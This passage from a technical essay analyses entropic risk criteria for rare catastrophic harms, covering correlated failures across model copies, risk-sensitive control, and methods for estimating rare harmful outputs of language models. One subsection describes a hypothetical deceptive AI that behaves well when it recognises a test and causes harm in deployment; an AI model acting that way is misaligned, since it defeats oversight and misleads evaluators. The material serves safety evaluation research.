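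The nested criterion lacks a direct connection to the total cost. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), a survey, calls risk applied to the total somewhat easier to interpret. When γ is below 1, the nested score depends on both what the outcome is and when chance determines it. In the earlier example, a harm has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at step 500, with λ = 10 and γ = 0.99. If chance determines the outcome in the transition just before step 500, the nested score is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. If chance determines it in the first transition and the damage still arrives at step 500, the score is 7 × 10⁻⁹, as low as under the ordinary discounted criterion. The total cost has the same distribution in both cases.

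So the nested criterion restores caution about late accidents but not about early mistakes with delayed consequences. It would give an agent almost no penalty for introducing a fatal flaw at the start of a project. Mortensen and Talebi describe a different tradeoff, in which controlling the risk of the total can still let an agent enter dangerous states along the way, while the nested criterion discourages this at every step, sometimes too strongly. If the task has a definite end, setting γ = 1 removes the discount and avoids the choice, because the two criteria then coincide.

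### Many copies of the same system

Let a developer run N copies, each with a random cost C. If the copies fail independently, the risk of the fleet is N × R(λ). If they all fail together, the total cost is NC, and

(1/λ) log E[exp(λNC)] = N × R(Nλ).

Perfect correlation thus multiplies the risk parameter by the number of copies. With a harm of cost 1 and probability one in a million per copy, and λ = 0.01, the figures are:

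| Copies | Expected cost | Risk, independent failures | Risk, all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 620 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8,600 |

The last two columns have the same average but different entropic risks. In the dual formula, the adversary incurs a penalty of 13.8/λ, or about 1,380 units here, for making a one-in-a-million event certain. If the copies fail independently, the adversary gains only one unit for each such penalty. If one event makes 10,000 copies fail, the adversary gains 10,000 units, or about 8,600 after the penalty. Joint failure starts to add noticeably to entropic risk at about 1,380 copies, where the gain equals the penalty.

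The fleet's risk can stay high even if failures are only partly correlated. Suppose 99 percent of each copy's failure probability is independent and the remaining 1 percent, a probability of one in a hundred million, comes from a cause common to all copies. The fleet's risk is still about 8,200, so a developer who has shown that nearly all failures are independent has hardly reduced it.

Copies of one model share their weights, so an input that reliably makes one copy fail will do the same to the others. When failures come from random sampling of outputs, they are closer to independent, since each copy samples separately. Two systems with the same failure rate per query can therefore have very different risks across all their copies.

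This also limits what one can learn from scoring copies separately. For independent decisions within an organisation, Mu and colleagues show that decentralised choices are sure to avoid a plainly inferior combined result only if all members use the same monotone additive rule, such as entropic risk with a common λ. But when failures depend on each other, the average is the only such rule whose individual scores always add up to the right total. In the example, scoring a copy alone justifies an extra ordinary cost of about 0.000001 to eliminate its harm, whereas the fleet's joint risk justifies 0.86 per copy, so someone has to evaluate the fleet as a whole.

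A value of λ that is almost neutral for one copy can be extreme for a fleet. With 10,000 copies and λ = 0.01, a joint failure of probability 10⁻⁴⁰ still has a risk of about 790, so the problem with minimising the worst case returns. λ would have to lie between about 0.0014 and 0.0092 for the criterion to respond to a joint failure of probability one in a million but not to one of probability 10⁻⁴⁰. Both limits are inversely proportional to the size of the fleet.

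### Disturbances in linear control

Control engineers have the most complete theory of exponential criteria for accumulating costs, though for a narrow class of systems in which the state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost at each step is quadratic. David Jacobson solved the control problem for these systems in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (1973). He found that the best controller is also the best one in a noise-free game where an opponent chooses the disturbances.

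The equivalence rests on a property of Gaussian integrals. As *iRiSC* (2021) explains, one can replace the integral of an exponential of a quadratic by an optimisation of that quadratic. Let z be the state before a disturbance w of variance σ², and let the future cost be P(z + w)²/2. Up to a constant that does not affect the choice of action, its entropic risk is

max over w of { P(z + w)²/2 − w²/(2λσ²) }.

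Moehle's adversary also picks a single disturbance, but in general this gives only a lower bound on the risk, whereas here the adversary's choice determines the optimal controller exactly.

The risk is infinite once λPσ² reaches 1, just as it was for the single quadratic cost when λ was too large. Since P depends on the controller, a better controller can keep the risk finite at larger λ, but only up to a critical value, called the point of neurotic breakdown. This point is associated with Peter Whittle, who extended Jacobson's solution to systems with imperfect observations in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (1981).

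A small example shows the approach to that point. Let x be a vehicle's distance from its lane's centre, u the correction and w a disturbance of variance 1, so that the next x is x + u + w, and let each step cost (x² + u²)/2. Solving the recursion in Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of lecture slides, for an endless run gives:

| λ | Share of x corrected per step | Average cost per step | Entropic risk per step | Largest amplification |
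|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 62% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 76% | 0.84 | 1.16 | 2.7 |
| 0.40 | 88% | 0.90 | 1.75 | 2.3 |
| 0.49 | 99% | 0.99 | 3.71 | 2.0 |

At λ = 0.5 the risk becomes infinite. If a controller corrects the whole displacement at once, each disturbance w adds w²/2 to the cost as displacement and w²/2 as correction, and the average of exp(λw²) is infinite from λ = 0.5 on. Gentler corrections do worse because they let disturbances accumulate. Below λ = 0.5, caution raises the average cost only a little, and never above 1. In Stanford's own example, a chain of coupled states, raising λ from near 0 to 2 increases the average cost from 0.32 to 0.39 and cuts the entropic risk at λ = 2 from 1.06 to 0.74.

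The last column of the table is the largest possible ratio of the total of x² + u² to the total of w², over all sequences of disturbances. Its square root is the H-infinity norm, the standard measure in robust control of how strongly a system can amplify disturbances with no known distribution. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) uses the result that this ratio is below 1/λ for the optimal controller. At λ = 0.4 the limit is 2.5 and the actual ratio is 2.3. The controller also stays stable if the designer's model is wrong, as long as the H-infinity norm of the error is at most √λ.

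Many controllers can meet the same H-infinity limit. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, proved that the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is the long-run risk-sensitive controller. This connected a criterion based on probabilities with H-infinity control, where researchers had tried to avoid using probabilities.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, point out that the cost may remain finite up to the edge of the permitted set of controllers, so a learning algorithm can reach the breakdown without warning. In the vehicle example at λ = 0.4, a controller that corrects 81.7 percent of the displacement has a risk of about 2.1 per step, and one that corrects 81.6 percent has infinite risk. Training that aims only to lower the cost could cross the edge. Two of the three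 training methods they study provably stay inside the set without an explicit check.

This kind of robustness extends to nonlinear systems but has a limit there too. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk-Sensitive Control*, derive it from the dual formula, which bounds the expected cost when the assumed probabilities are wrong. In continuous time, the bound covers errors in how the system tends to move but not in the strength of the noise. Any change in that strength makes the KL divergence infinite, so a designer who has underestimated the noise gets no guarantee. Dupuis and colleagues suggest starting from a broader model of the noise.

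## Estimating the criterion when catastrophes are absent from the sample

The figures so far assume that we know how probable each output is. In practice a developer has to estimate the criterion. The simplest way is to sample n outputs, measure their costs c₁ to cₙ, and use the sample average in place of the true one:

R̂(λ) = (1/λ) log[(exp(λc₁) + … + exp(λcₙ)) / n].

A one-in-a-million harm is absent from a sample of 100,000 outputs about nine times in ten. When it is absent and every other output has a loss of 0, the estimate is zero at every λ.

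If the harm does appear, it usually appears once, so it looks ten times as common as it is. For a harm of cost 1, the results are:

| λ | True entropic risk | Estimate with one harm in 100,000 samples | Share of the gradient weight on that one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000017 | 0.000017 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.0022 | 0.020 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 99.98% |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.77 | almost 100% |

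At λ = 20, the estimate is 0 about nine times in ten and usually 0.42 otherwise. Over many repetitions it averages 0.041, far below the true value of 0.31. The sample average of exp(λC) is unbiased, but taking the logarithm shrinks its rare large values, which biases the estimate downwards.

A sample with no harmful outputs still puts an upper limit on the risk. If 100,000 outputs contain no harm, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the probability of harm per output is below about 3 in 100,000. At λ = 20, that is compatible with any entropic risk from 0 to 0.48, so a developer who reports zero is choosing the most optimistic value in the range. Calculating the upper limit on entropic risk also requires knowing how severe the unseen harm could be.

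When a harm contributes substantially to the risk, estimating its probability p to within an order of magnitude is often good enough. The risk is then about M − log(1/p)/λ, so a tenfold error in p changes it by 2.3/λ, or 0.12 at λ = 20. At λ = 10, where the harm contributes little, the same error changes the risk about ninefold. An estimate of zero, however, leaves the harm out of the risk entirely.

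### Gradients that depend on one sample

Training needs the gradient of the estimate, meaning its rate of change with each of the model's parameters. If the parameters affect the costs, differentiating R̂ gives

∇R̂ = w₁∇c₁ + … + wₙ∇cₙ, with wᵢ = exp(λcᵢ) / (exp(λc₁) + … + exp(λcₙ)).

These weights are a softmax, the operation that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities. When λ is near 0, every sample has weight close to 1/n. A single harmful output among harmless ones gets about half the total weight when λ times its loss reaches log n, which is 11.5 for 100,000 samples.

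A language model's parameters affect how probable an output is but not how harmful it is. The gradient estimate is then (1/λ) times the sum of wᵢ∇log π(xᵢ), where π(xᵢ) is the probability of output xᵢ under the policy. If no sampled output is harmful, all the weights are equal and the sum is noise around zero, so it contains no information about the harm. If one is harmful and λ = 20, the training step does almost nothing except make that string less likely. Whether it also makes other equally harmful strings less likely depends on how the model generalises.

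In 2020, Tian Li and colleagues proposed training on R̂, which they called tilted empirical risk minimisation, and they gave a longer account in *On tilted losses in machine learning* (2023). They also allow a negative λ, which makes training less sensitive to outliers. The method is harder to apply to large models because they train on minibatches, small random subsets of the data, and the entropic risk of a dataset is not the average of the entropic risks of its minibatches. The blogger alexshtf points out that applying the softmax weights within each minibatch minimises only an approximation of the tilted loss.

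The approximation can be very poor. Suppose the 100,000 samples include one harm and training uses batches of 100 at λ = 20. The batch with the harm has an entropic risk of 0.77 and the other 999 have zero, so the average over batches is 0.00077, while the entropic risk of the full dataset is 0.42. With one sample per batch, the logarithm undoes the exponential and training minimises the plain average cost, whatever λ is.

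One could drop the logarithm and minimise the average of exp(λc), which has the same minimum and does split across batches. alexshtf tried this on a toy problem, fitting a line to 100 noisy points. With λ = 1, training worked only for step sizes between about 0.00001 and 0.00002. Smaller steps made little progress, and larger ones made the numbers overflow. A partial remedy uses the identity

log z = min over v of { z exp(v) − v } − 1.

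Applying this to the average of exp(λc) adds one parameter, v, to the training problem and turns the objective into the average of exp(λc + v) − v over samples. The best v is minus the logarithm of the average exponential, so it offsets the largest terms. A much wider range of step sizes worked, but this was tested only on line fitting.

### Learning over many steps

The same problem arises when an agent learns the recursion for long tasks from experience. The recursion contains (1/λ) log E[exp(λV(s′))], but the agent usually observes one next state s′ at a time. With a single sample, the formula reduces to V(s′), so the agent learns the ordinary average.

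The usual solution is to learn Z = exp(λV) instead of V. Z satisfies a recursion with no logarithm, so single samples give unbiased estimates. But Z can be extremely large or small. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained a network to predict Z on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, at four settings of the risk parameter. At three of them, the network failed to find an optimal policy because its predictions and gradients either shrank almost to zero or exploded.

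Their network outputs log Z instead. If x is the network's prediction and y is its target, the squared error between the exponentials has a gradient proportional to exp(x)(exp(x) − exp(y)). They factor out the larger exponential, leaving a second factor between −1 and 1. They then rescale the large factor by subtracting a constant in the exponent, and clip what remains. With these changes, the network learned an optimal policy at all four settings.

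They also derive the gradient for a deterministic policy. This gradient needs no exponentiated values, but it weights states by the tilted distribution. Their practical algorithm trains on stored experience and replaces the tilted weights with how often each state appears in that experience. They prove that sufficiently small steps in this approximate direction do not make a policy worse if the policy has separate parameters for each state.

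In a 10 × 10 grid where each move cost 1 and falling off a cliff cost 10, a table-based learner that stored Z directly took a long route away from the cliff at λ = 1. At λ = 10, its values became extremely large and it could not reach the goal. At that setting, the exponential of λ times the cliff's cost is exp(100), or about 3 × 10⁴³, which is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. Granados and Pacheco tested the full algorithm on three simulated robots (Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant) that could run in either direction but received very noisy rewards in one part of the track. The algorithm mostly avoided the noisy region and earned more than an earlier exponential method on all three robots. It roughly matched the best competing method overall and beat it on Ant.

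These tests show that training can be stable with an exponential criterion. They don't test rare catastrophes, because a robot in the noisy region encounters the noise at every step and has plenty of data about it.

In *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025) replace the squared error with exp(δ) − δ − 1, where δ is λ times the gap between the sampled future cost and the prediction. This loss depends only on the gap, and its minimum is at the correct entropic risk. This is the blogger's identity again, with v = −λV. They point out that squaring the difference of exponentials multiplies the error by a factor that depends on the value itself. In terms of costs, the factor is exp(2λV), so at λ = 1 a state whose future cost is 5 units higher gets about 22,000 times the weight. In stock-trading and hedging problems with known solutions,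 the new loss was more accurate than the alternatives.

None of these remedies makes training less dependent on a single harmful sample. In the example with one harm among 100,000 samples and λ = 20, the best v gives the harmful sample a multiplier of about 100,000 and each harmless one a multiplier of about 0.0002. Clipping the multiplier at 10 would stabilise training, but only by cutting the harmful sample's share of the total weight from 99.98 percent to about a third, even though the criterion is meant to emphasise that sample.

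### How the number of samples grows

There are theorems on how much data the nested criterion for discounted costs requires. The setting has S states and A actions, a cost of at most 1 per step, and a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. Mortensen and Talebi analyse a simple algorithm that samples every state and action equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and solves the recursion as if these were exact. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs to estimate the optimal values to within ε is at most

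SA exp(2λ/(1 − γ)) / (ε²λ²(1 − γ)²).

They also prove that any algorithm needs at least SA exp(λ/(1 − γ)) / (ε²λ²) samples in the worst case. In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues analysed the same algorithm more carefully and removed the 2 from the exponent of the upper bound. The upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². The upper bound for finding a good policy is larger by a further factor of min(S, 1/(1 − γ)²).

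With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps. The exponential factor in the lower bound is 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and 490 million at λ = 0.2. The original upper bound contained the squares of these factors. Doubling the horizon at fixed λ increases the exponential factor as much as doubling λ does. For the plain average, the number of samples grows only with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the horizon requires eight times as many samples.

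The exponent λ/(1 − γ) is λ times the largest possible total discounted cost, 1/(1 − γ). By the log(1/p) rule, the rarest event that noticeably affects the score has a probability of about exp(−λ/(1 − γ)). The exponential factor in the bound is one over that probability, which is roughly the number of samples it takes to see such an event once. A large λ therefore makes the score depend on events that a learner can expect to see only after exponentially many samples.

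### Sampling from a more harmful model

These bounds assume that the learner samples from the true distribution and knows nothing else about it. A developer with access to a language model's weights knows more, because the model provides the exact probability of any string. That makes importance sampling possible. The developer samples from a different distribution Q, under which harm is more common, and multiplies each result by P/Q to correct for the change:

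E_P[exp(λC)] = E_Q[(P/Q) exp(λC)].

The best possible Q is the tilted distribution, because every sample then gives the same product, which is the exact answer. But computing P/Q would require knowing that answer beforehand, so a practical method needs a rough approximation of the tilted distribution.

Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model under test. They collect harmful and harmless examples and take the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two sets. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model generates text makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they mix the two models' token probabilities, and they may switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings on 10 percent of the queries. For each query, they then sample 1,000 answers from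 the unsafe version and have a judge mark each as harmful or not. They average P/Q over all 1,000 answers, counting harmless ones as zero, where P and Q are the answer's probabilities under the original model and the unsafe version.

The tests covered five models, with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters, and 313 harmful requests. The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The savings also held for flattery and made-up facts in two of the models, and were larger when the behaviour was rarer.

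The comparison can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000, because Angell and colleagues left out queries for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harm. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 leave a 95 percent interval from 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some of their estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Microsoft's Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimate for a reworded version of that request is 0.0015, so an accurate figure for one phrasing is a poor guide to how the model will respond to real users. A sample of phrasings is more useful, since estimates for 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests predicted fairly well how bad the worst of the others would be.

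The method estimates a probability because its judge gives only a yes or no. If all harms have the same cost M and other answers cost 0, that probability p determines the exponential average, which is 1 + p(exp(λM) − 1). With graded costs, one could use the same samples and average (P/Q)exp(λC) instead, but the choice of unsafe model would then matter more. Suppose the original model produces harms of cost 1 and cost 2, each with probability one in a million, and the unsafe model produces only harms of cost 1. The estimated probability of harm is then half the true one, which is a small error by the standards of the field. The estimated entropic risk at λ = 20 is 0.31, while the true value is 1.31.

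Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate the exponential average itself. They sample from the tilted distribution with a random walk over texts. Each step cuts the current text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours texts with higher loss. They start with a weak tilt and gradually strengthen it, then combine the samples from all the tilts by solving a set of equations whose unknowns are the exponential averages at each λ. Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ gives the entropic risk.

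Their model was TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, and the quantity of interest was the reading difficulty of a text. With the same number of generated tokens, about 400 million, the method reached texts orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could find. Some estimates in the far tail differed by nearly their whole value between full runs and runs half as long, so those estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude, which, as we saw, can be enough for entropic risk.

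The larger obstacle is that the walk needs a cost that varies gradually between texts. Reading difficulty does, so the walk can move towards harder texts a little at a time. If every text costs 0 except a few catastrophic ones, the walk has no guidance until it reaches a catastrophe by chance. Dorman and colleagues recommend using a smoother substitute in such cases, such as a reward model's score. The result then depends on whether moving towards higher scores brings the walk closer to catastrophes.

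### Finding rare inputs

When the danger lies in rare inputs, one must estimate how often a random input triggers a bad output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets up a benchmark for this, using transformers with one, two and four layers that always output the most likely next token. The task is to estimate how often a model outputs a given token when the input is random text from one of eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish words. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few in most cases for the token to appear even once under ordinary sampling.

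Two of their methods use importance sampling. The simpler one adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raises the score of the target output. The other takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time, and samples each input in proportion to its original probability times exp(score/T), where T is a temperature. This is a tilted distribution with the target's score as the cost and 1/T as λ. Reweighting the samples to estimate a probability requires estimating the average of exp(score/T), so the method could also estimate entropic risk if a usable cost replaced the score, although the walk also uses the score's gradient to choose its moves.

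A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on n random inputs and records the activations just before the output. None of these inputs needs to trigger the target token. The method splits each activation into a part along the direction most relevant to the token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder to make n² artificial activations. As designed, it estimates only a probability, which is the fraction of these artificial activations that would produce the token. If the two parts are independent and contribute equally, about 1,000 runs are enough to detect a one-in-a-million event.

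Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with p/q − log(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. This is the Itakura-Saito loss again, and it penalises underestimates more. The averages over the eight sources were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
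| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An estimate that is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high has a loss of 1.48. The random walk's typical error on the largest model, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about five. An error of that size changes the entropic risk at λ = 20 by only 0.08 when the harm dominates the score.

However, these scores overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the outputs with a formula fitted to known probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating the risk of a real catastrophe has no such probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Both importance samplers often returned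 zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition did not, but its estimates were too high, especially for those tokens.

Another method uses splitting. It takes a population of activations and measures how far the target token's score is from being the highest. In each round, it discards the activations beyond a cutoff distance, replaces them with copies of the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting them cross back over the cutoff. It repeats this until the target token has the highest score, then estimates the probability by multiplying the fractions that survived each round. If half survive each time, twenty rounds correspond to a probability of about one in a million.

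When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about the same loss as quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Splitting on a graded cost would give the probability of exceeding each cost level, from which one can compute the exponential average. Parulekar and Liu split on the token's score, so their version gives only a probability. Their version also samples from a simplified model of the activations, and they attribute some severe underestimates to that simplification.

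All of these experiments concern single tokens from very small models. Wu and Hilton suggest that the single-token restriction is less limiting than it looks, since the token could be a judge's "yes" when asked whether an output is harmful. The search would then have to work through both the model and the judge.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophe without searching for bad inputs. Its proposal treats the model and a catastrophe detector as one large network and tracks a probability distribution through it. The simplest version approximates the activations at each layer as Gaussian. It computes their mean and covariance after the next layer's operation, replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, and repeats this until it reaches the detector's output. In the Center's example,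 the detector fires only if 20 features are active at once, each with probability 1/100. Treating the features as independent gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for any search to confirm.

The independence assumption matters a great deal, because the probability is 1/100 if a common cause activates all 20 features together. The Center also warns that fitting each layer's typical behaviour may miss a feature that matters only in catastrophes. When it described the programme in 2024, its methods had not beaten importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu report that Wu and others used a related method to outperform sampling in 2026, but on wide networks with random weights instead of trained ones.

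The basic version gives a probability, since the detector outputs yes or no. One could replace the detector with a network that outputs a cost and compute the exponential average from the final distribution. But if that distribution is Gaussian, the entropic risk is exactly the mean plus λ/2 times the variance, which is the approximation that fails for rare harms. A useful version would need to describe the tail much more accurately.

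### When a model recognises the test

Every method in this section estimates how often harm occurs under test conditions. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists low-probability estimation among its open problems and raises the concern that a system trying to subvert oversight may misbehave only in the rare cases where oversight will fail. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even a perfect estimate of how often it causes harm in testing will understate how often it does so in deployment.

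Suppose a system causes harm on one in a million queries that it classifies as deployment and never on queries that it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99.9 percent of tests, its rate of harm in testing is one in a billion. At λ = 20, the entropic risk is 0.02 in testing and 0.31 in deployment.

The Alignment Research Center thinks the remaining 0.1 percent could help distinguish deceptive systems from benign ones. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign system should almost never take one by accident, whereas a deceptive system takes one when it mistakes a test for real use. Even an inaccurate estimate could tell the two apart if it could detect a one-in-a-billion event. Wu and Hilton's benchmark includes probabilities that low only for single-token outputs, and the importance samplers often return zero for them.

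## What the risk parameter means when the cost has no natural scale

The examples so far have used settings such as λ = 20 for a harm of cost 1. The value 20 is meaningful only relative to that cost. Only the product λC affects the ranking of policies, so doubling every cost has the same effect on the ranking as doubling λ. Adding a constant to every cost does not change the ranking.

Suppose a judge rates answers from 0 to 1, with 1 the worst. One policy always gets 0.05. Another gets 0 on 99 answers in a hundred and 1 on the other. At λ = 1 their entropic risks are 0.05 and 0.017, so the second policy has the lower risk. Multiplying the ratings by 10 while keeping λ = 1 changes the risks to 0.5 and 5.4, so the first policy now has the lower risk. The second policy has the lower average cost on both scales.

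Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, call the risk parameter λ hard to interpret. They note that designers usually normalise rewards, which removes some of the problem with units. However, normalising makes λ comparable between two problems only if the largest cost represents the same amount of harm in both. A benchmark of rude replies and a benchmark of weapons advice may both have a maximum cost of 1, even though the worst weapons advice is far more harmful than the rudest reply.

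Their solution is to compute the optimal policy for every value of λ. In a planning problem with finitely many states, actions and steps, the optimal policy changes at only finitely many values of λ, so the list of policies is finite. The designer can then choose from the list using a measure that is easier to interpret, such as the probability that the total cost exceeds some threshold. Rescaling the costs changes which λ goes with which policy but not the policies on the list. This works for problems small enough to solve exactly, such as the inventory problem they test.

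For a language model, it is more practical to treat λ as an exchange rate between severity and rarity. An outcome with probability p and cost C adds p exp(λC) to the average exponential, so an outcome that is ten times rarer counts the same if its cost is higher by log(10)/λ, which is 0.115 at λ = 20. At that setting, one step on a judge's scale, from 0.5 to 0.75, offsets a 148-fold drop in probability. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) notes that economists call λ the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion. They call this attitude constant absolute risk aversion because the exchange rate is the same across the whole scale. A constant rate makes sense only if equal steps in the rating are equal steps in harm, and instructions for a judge are rarely written to ensure that.

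### Could a designer just give catastrophes a larger cost?

Minimising entropic risk is, as noted earlier, the same as minimising the average of exp(λC). It is therefore also the same as minimising the average of the transformed cost

D = (exp(λC) − 1)/λ,

which is 0 when C is 0. This raises an obvious objection. If the exponential criterion is only an average of a different cost, the designer could assign catastrophes a larger cost to begin with and use the ordinary average.

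The table gives the transformed cost of each rating on a five-point scale, relative to the transformed cost of a slightly bad answer, rated 0.25.

| λ | Rating 0.25 | Rating 0.5 | Rating 0.75 | Rating 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 17 | 59 |
| 10 | 1 | 13 | 162 | 1,970 |
| 20 | 1 | 149 | 22,000 | 3.3 million |

For a single choice with fully specified outcomes, the objection is right and the exponential is redundant. Someone who thinks a worst-rated answer is 3.3 million times as bad as a slightly bad one can assign costs in that ratio and minimise the average cost. Anyone who sets λ = 20 on this scale has made the same judgement, perhaps without noticing. Calculating the last column is probably the best way to check a proposed λ.

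A designer who can state preferences between gambles may not need λ. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that consistent preferences between gambles determine a utility function up to its unit and zero point. If a designer is indifferent between a guaranteed slightly bad answer and a 1 in 3.3 million chance of a worst-rated one, that fixes the ratio of their costs, and expected cost is then the right criterion.

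The exponential is useful when one cost scale has to serve many situations, most clearly when costs add up. If a designer assigns each harm a large cost and takes the average, ten simultaneous failures are ten times as bad as one, however large the cost is. To make them worse than that, the designer would have to assign a cost to every possible total. With the exponential, the cost of a single failure determines all of those costs. Squaring the total would also work, but then, as we saw, the best action can depend on costs the system has already incurred.

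The rule also covers outputs that nobody thought of in advance, as long as a judge can rate them. But it can't distinguish between outputs with the same rating. If the judge gives a 1 both to a vicious insult and to instructions for making a nerve agent, the two have the same transformed cost at every λ.

### Harm labelled only 0 or 1

Many harm classifiers output only yes or no. If harm has cost 1, everything else has cost 0, and p is the probability of harm, then the entropic risk is (1/λ) log(1 + p(exp(λ) − 1)), as in the one-in-a-million example. This rises with p at every λ, so it ranks policies by their probability of harm, which is also their average cost. Increasing λ from 1 to 50 makes the scores much larger but doesn't change which policy scores lowest.

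So when the score contains only yes/no labels, the exponential criterion ranks policies the same way as the average. The choice between them matters once the designer weighs harm against something else. The careful and careless policies compared earlier had different ordinary costs, and λ determined how much ordinary cost was acceptable to avoid the harm. The choice also matters when harms are counted over a long run, because the total can then exceed 1.

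Even with yes/no labels, the exponential can change the ranking, depending on where in the calculation the designer applies it. Prompts differ in their harm rate, the probability that an answer is harmful. The designer can pool all outputs and then apply the exponential, compute an entropic risk within each prompt and average the results, or apply the exponential to each prompt's harm rate.

Consider two policies with the same overall rate of harm, 1 percent. One answers every prompt harmfully 1 percent of the time. The other always does harm on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest. At λ = 5 the scores are:

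| Where the exponential applies | Harm spread over all prompts | Harm concentrated on 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs pooled | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Within each prompt | 0.181 | 0.010 |
| Over prompts' harm rates | 0.010 | 0.181 |

As with the two assistants compared earlier, pooling gives both policies the same score. The other two placements rank the policies in opposite orders, and the effect is large enough to outweigh a difference in total harm. With the exponential inside each prompt, a policy that always does harm on 10 percent of prompts scores 0.10 and still ranks better than the spread-out policy, even though it causes ten times as much harm.

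The reason is in the gradient. When the exponential applies within each prompt, reducing the harm rate p of one prompt by a small amount lowers the score in proportion to the weight

(e^λ − 1)/(λ(1 + (e^λ − 1)p)).

This weight shrinks as the harm rate p grows. At λ = 5, it is 25.7 for a prompt with a harm rate of 0.1 percent, 1.9 at 10 percent and 0.2 at 100 percent. Training therefore gives the most weight to prompts that are already nearly safe.

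*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this weight for training models on mathematics problems, where p is the probability that the model solves a problem. The emphasis on small p is useful there because it directs training to hard problems. The paper also shows that every prompt has a weight close to 1 when λ is near 0, and that the weight is proportional to 1/p when λ is very large. If p is instead the probability of harm, a very large λ makes halving a harm rate of one in a million count as much as halving a rate of one in two.

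*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this within-prompt objective for training, with a positive parameter on rewards, which favours rare successes. The paper describes negative values as risk-averse. If the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, a negative parameter gives exactly the weight above, with p as the harm rate. A developer who reversed the sign to protect the worst prompts would therefore give them less weight than the others.

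The within-prompt placement does suit the threat of users repeating a request until they get a harmful answer. Under that threat, a prompt with a harm rate of 1 percent is nearly as dangerous as one with a rate of 100 percent, and lowering the rate to one in a million is a large improvement. In practice, rare harms get less weight than in the formula, because Jiang and colleagues' method estimates the average exponential from a handful of sampled answers. With 16 answers per prompt and λ = 5, the effective weight of a very rare harm is about 2.7, compared with 29 in the formula.

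Protecting the worst prompts requires applying the exponential to each prompt's harm rate p. Each prompt's weight is then proportional to exp(λp), so at λ = 5 a prompt that always draws a harmful answer has 148 times the weight of a harmless one. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes the general version, with groups of examples in place of prompts, as a way to encourage fairness between groups. It also notes that if the estimated harm rate of each group is off by at most ε, the score is off by at most ε, whatever λ is. This error bound is far better than the pooled criterion's, but it does not account for a fatal prompt that is missing from the data.

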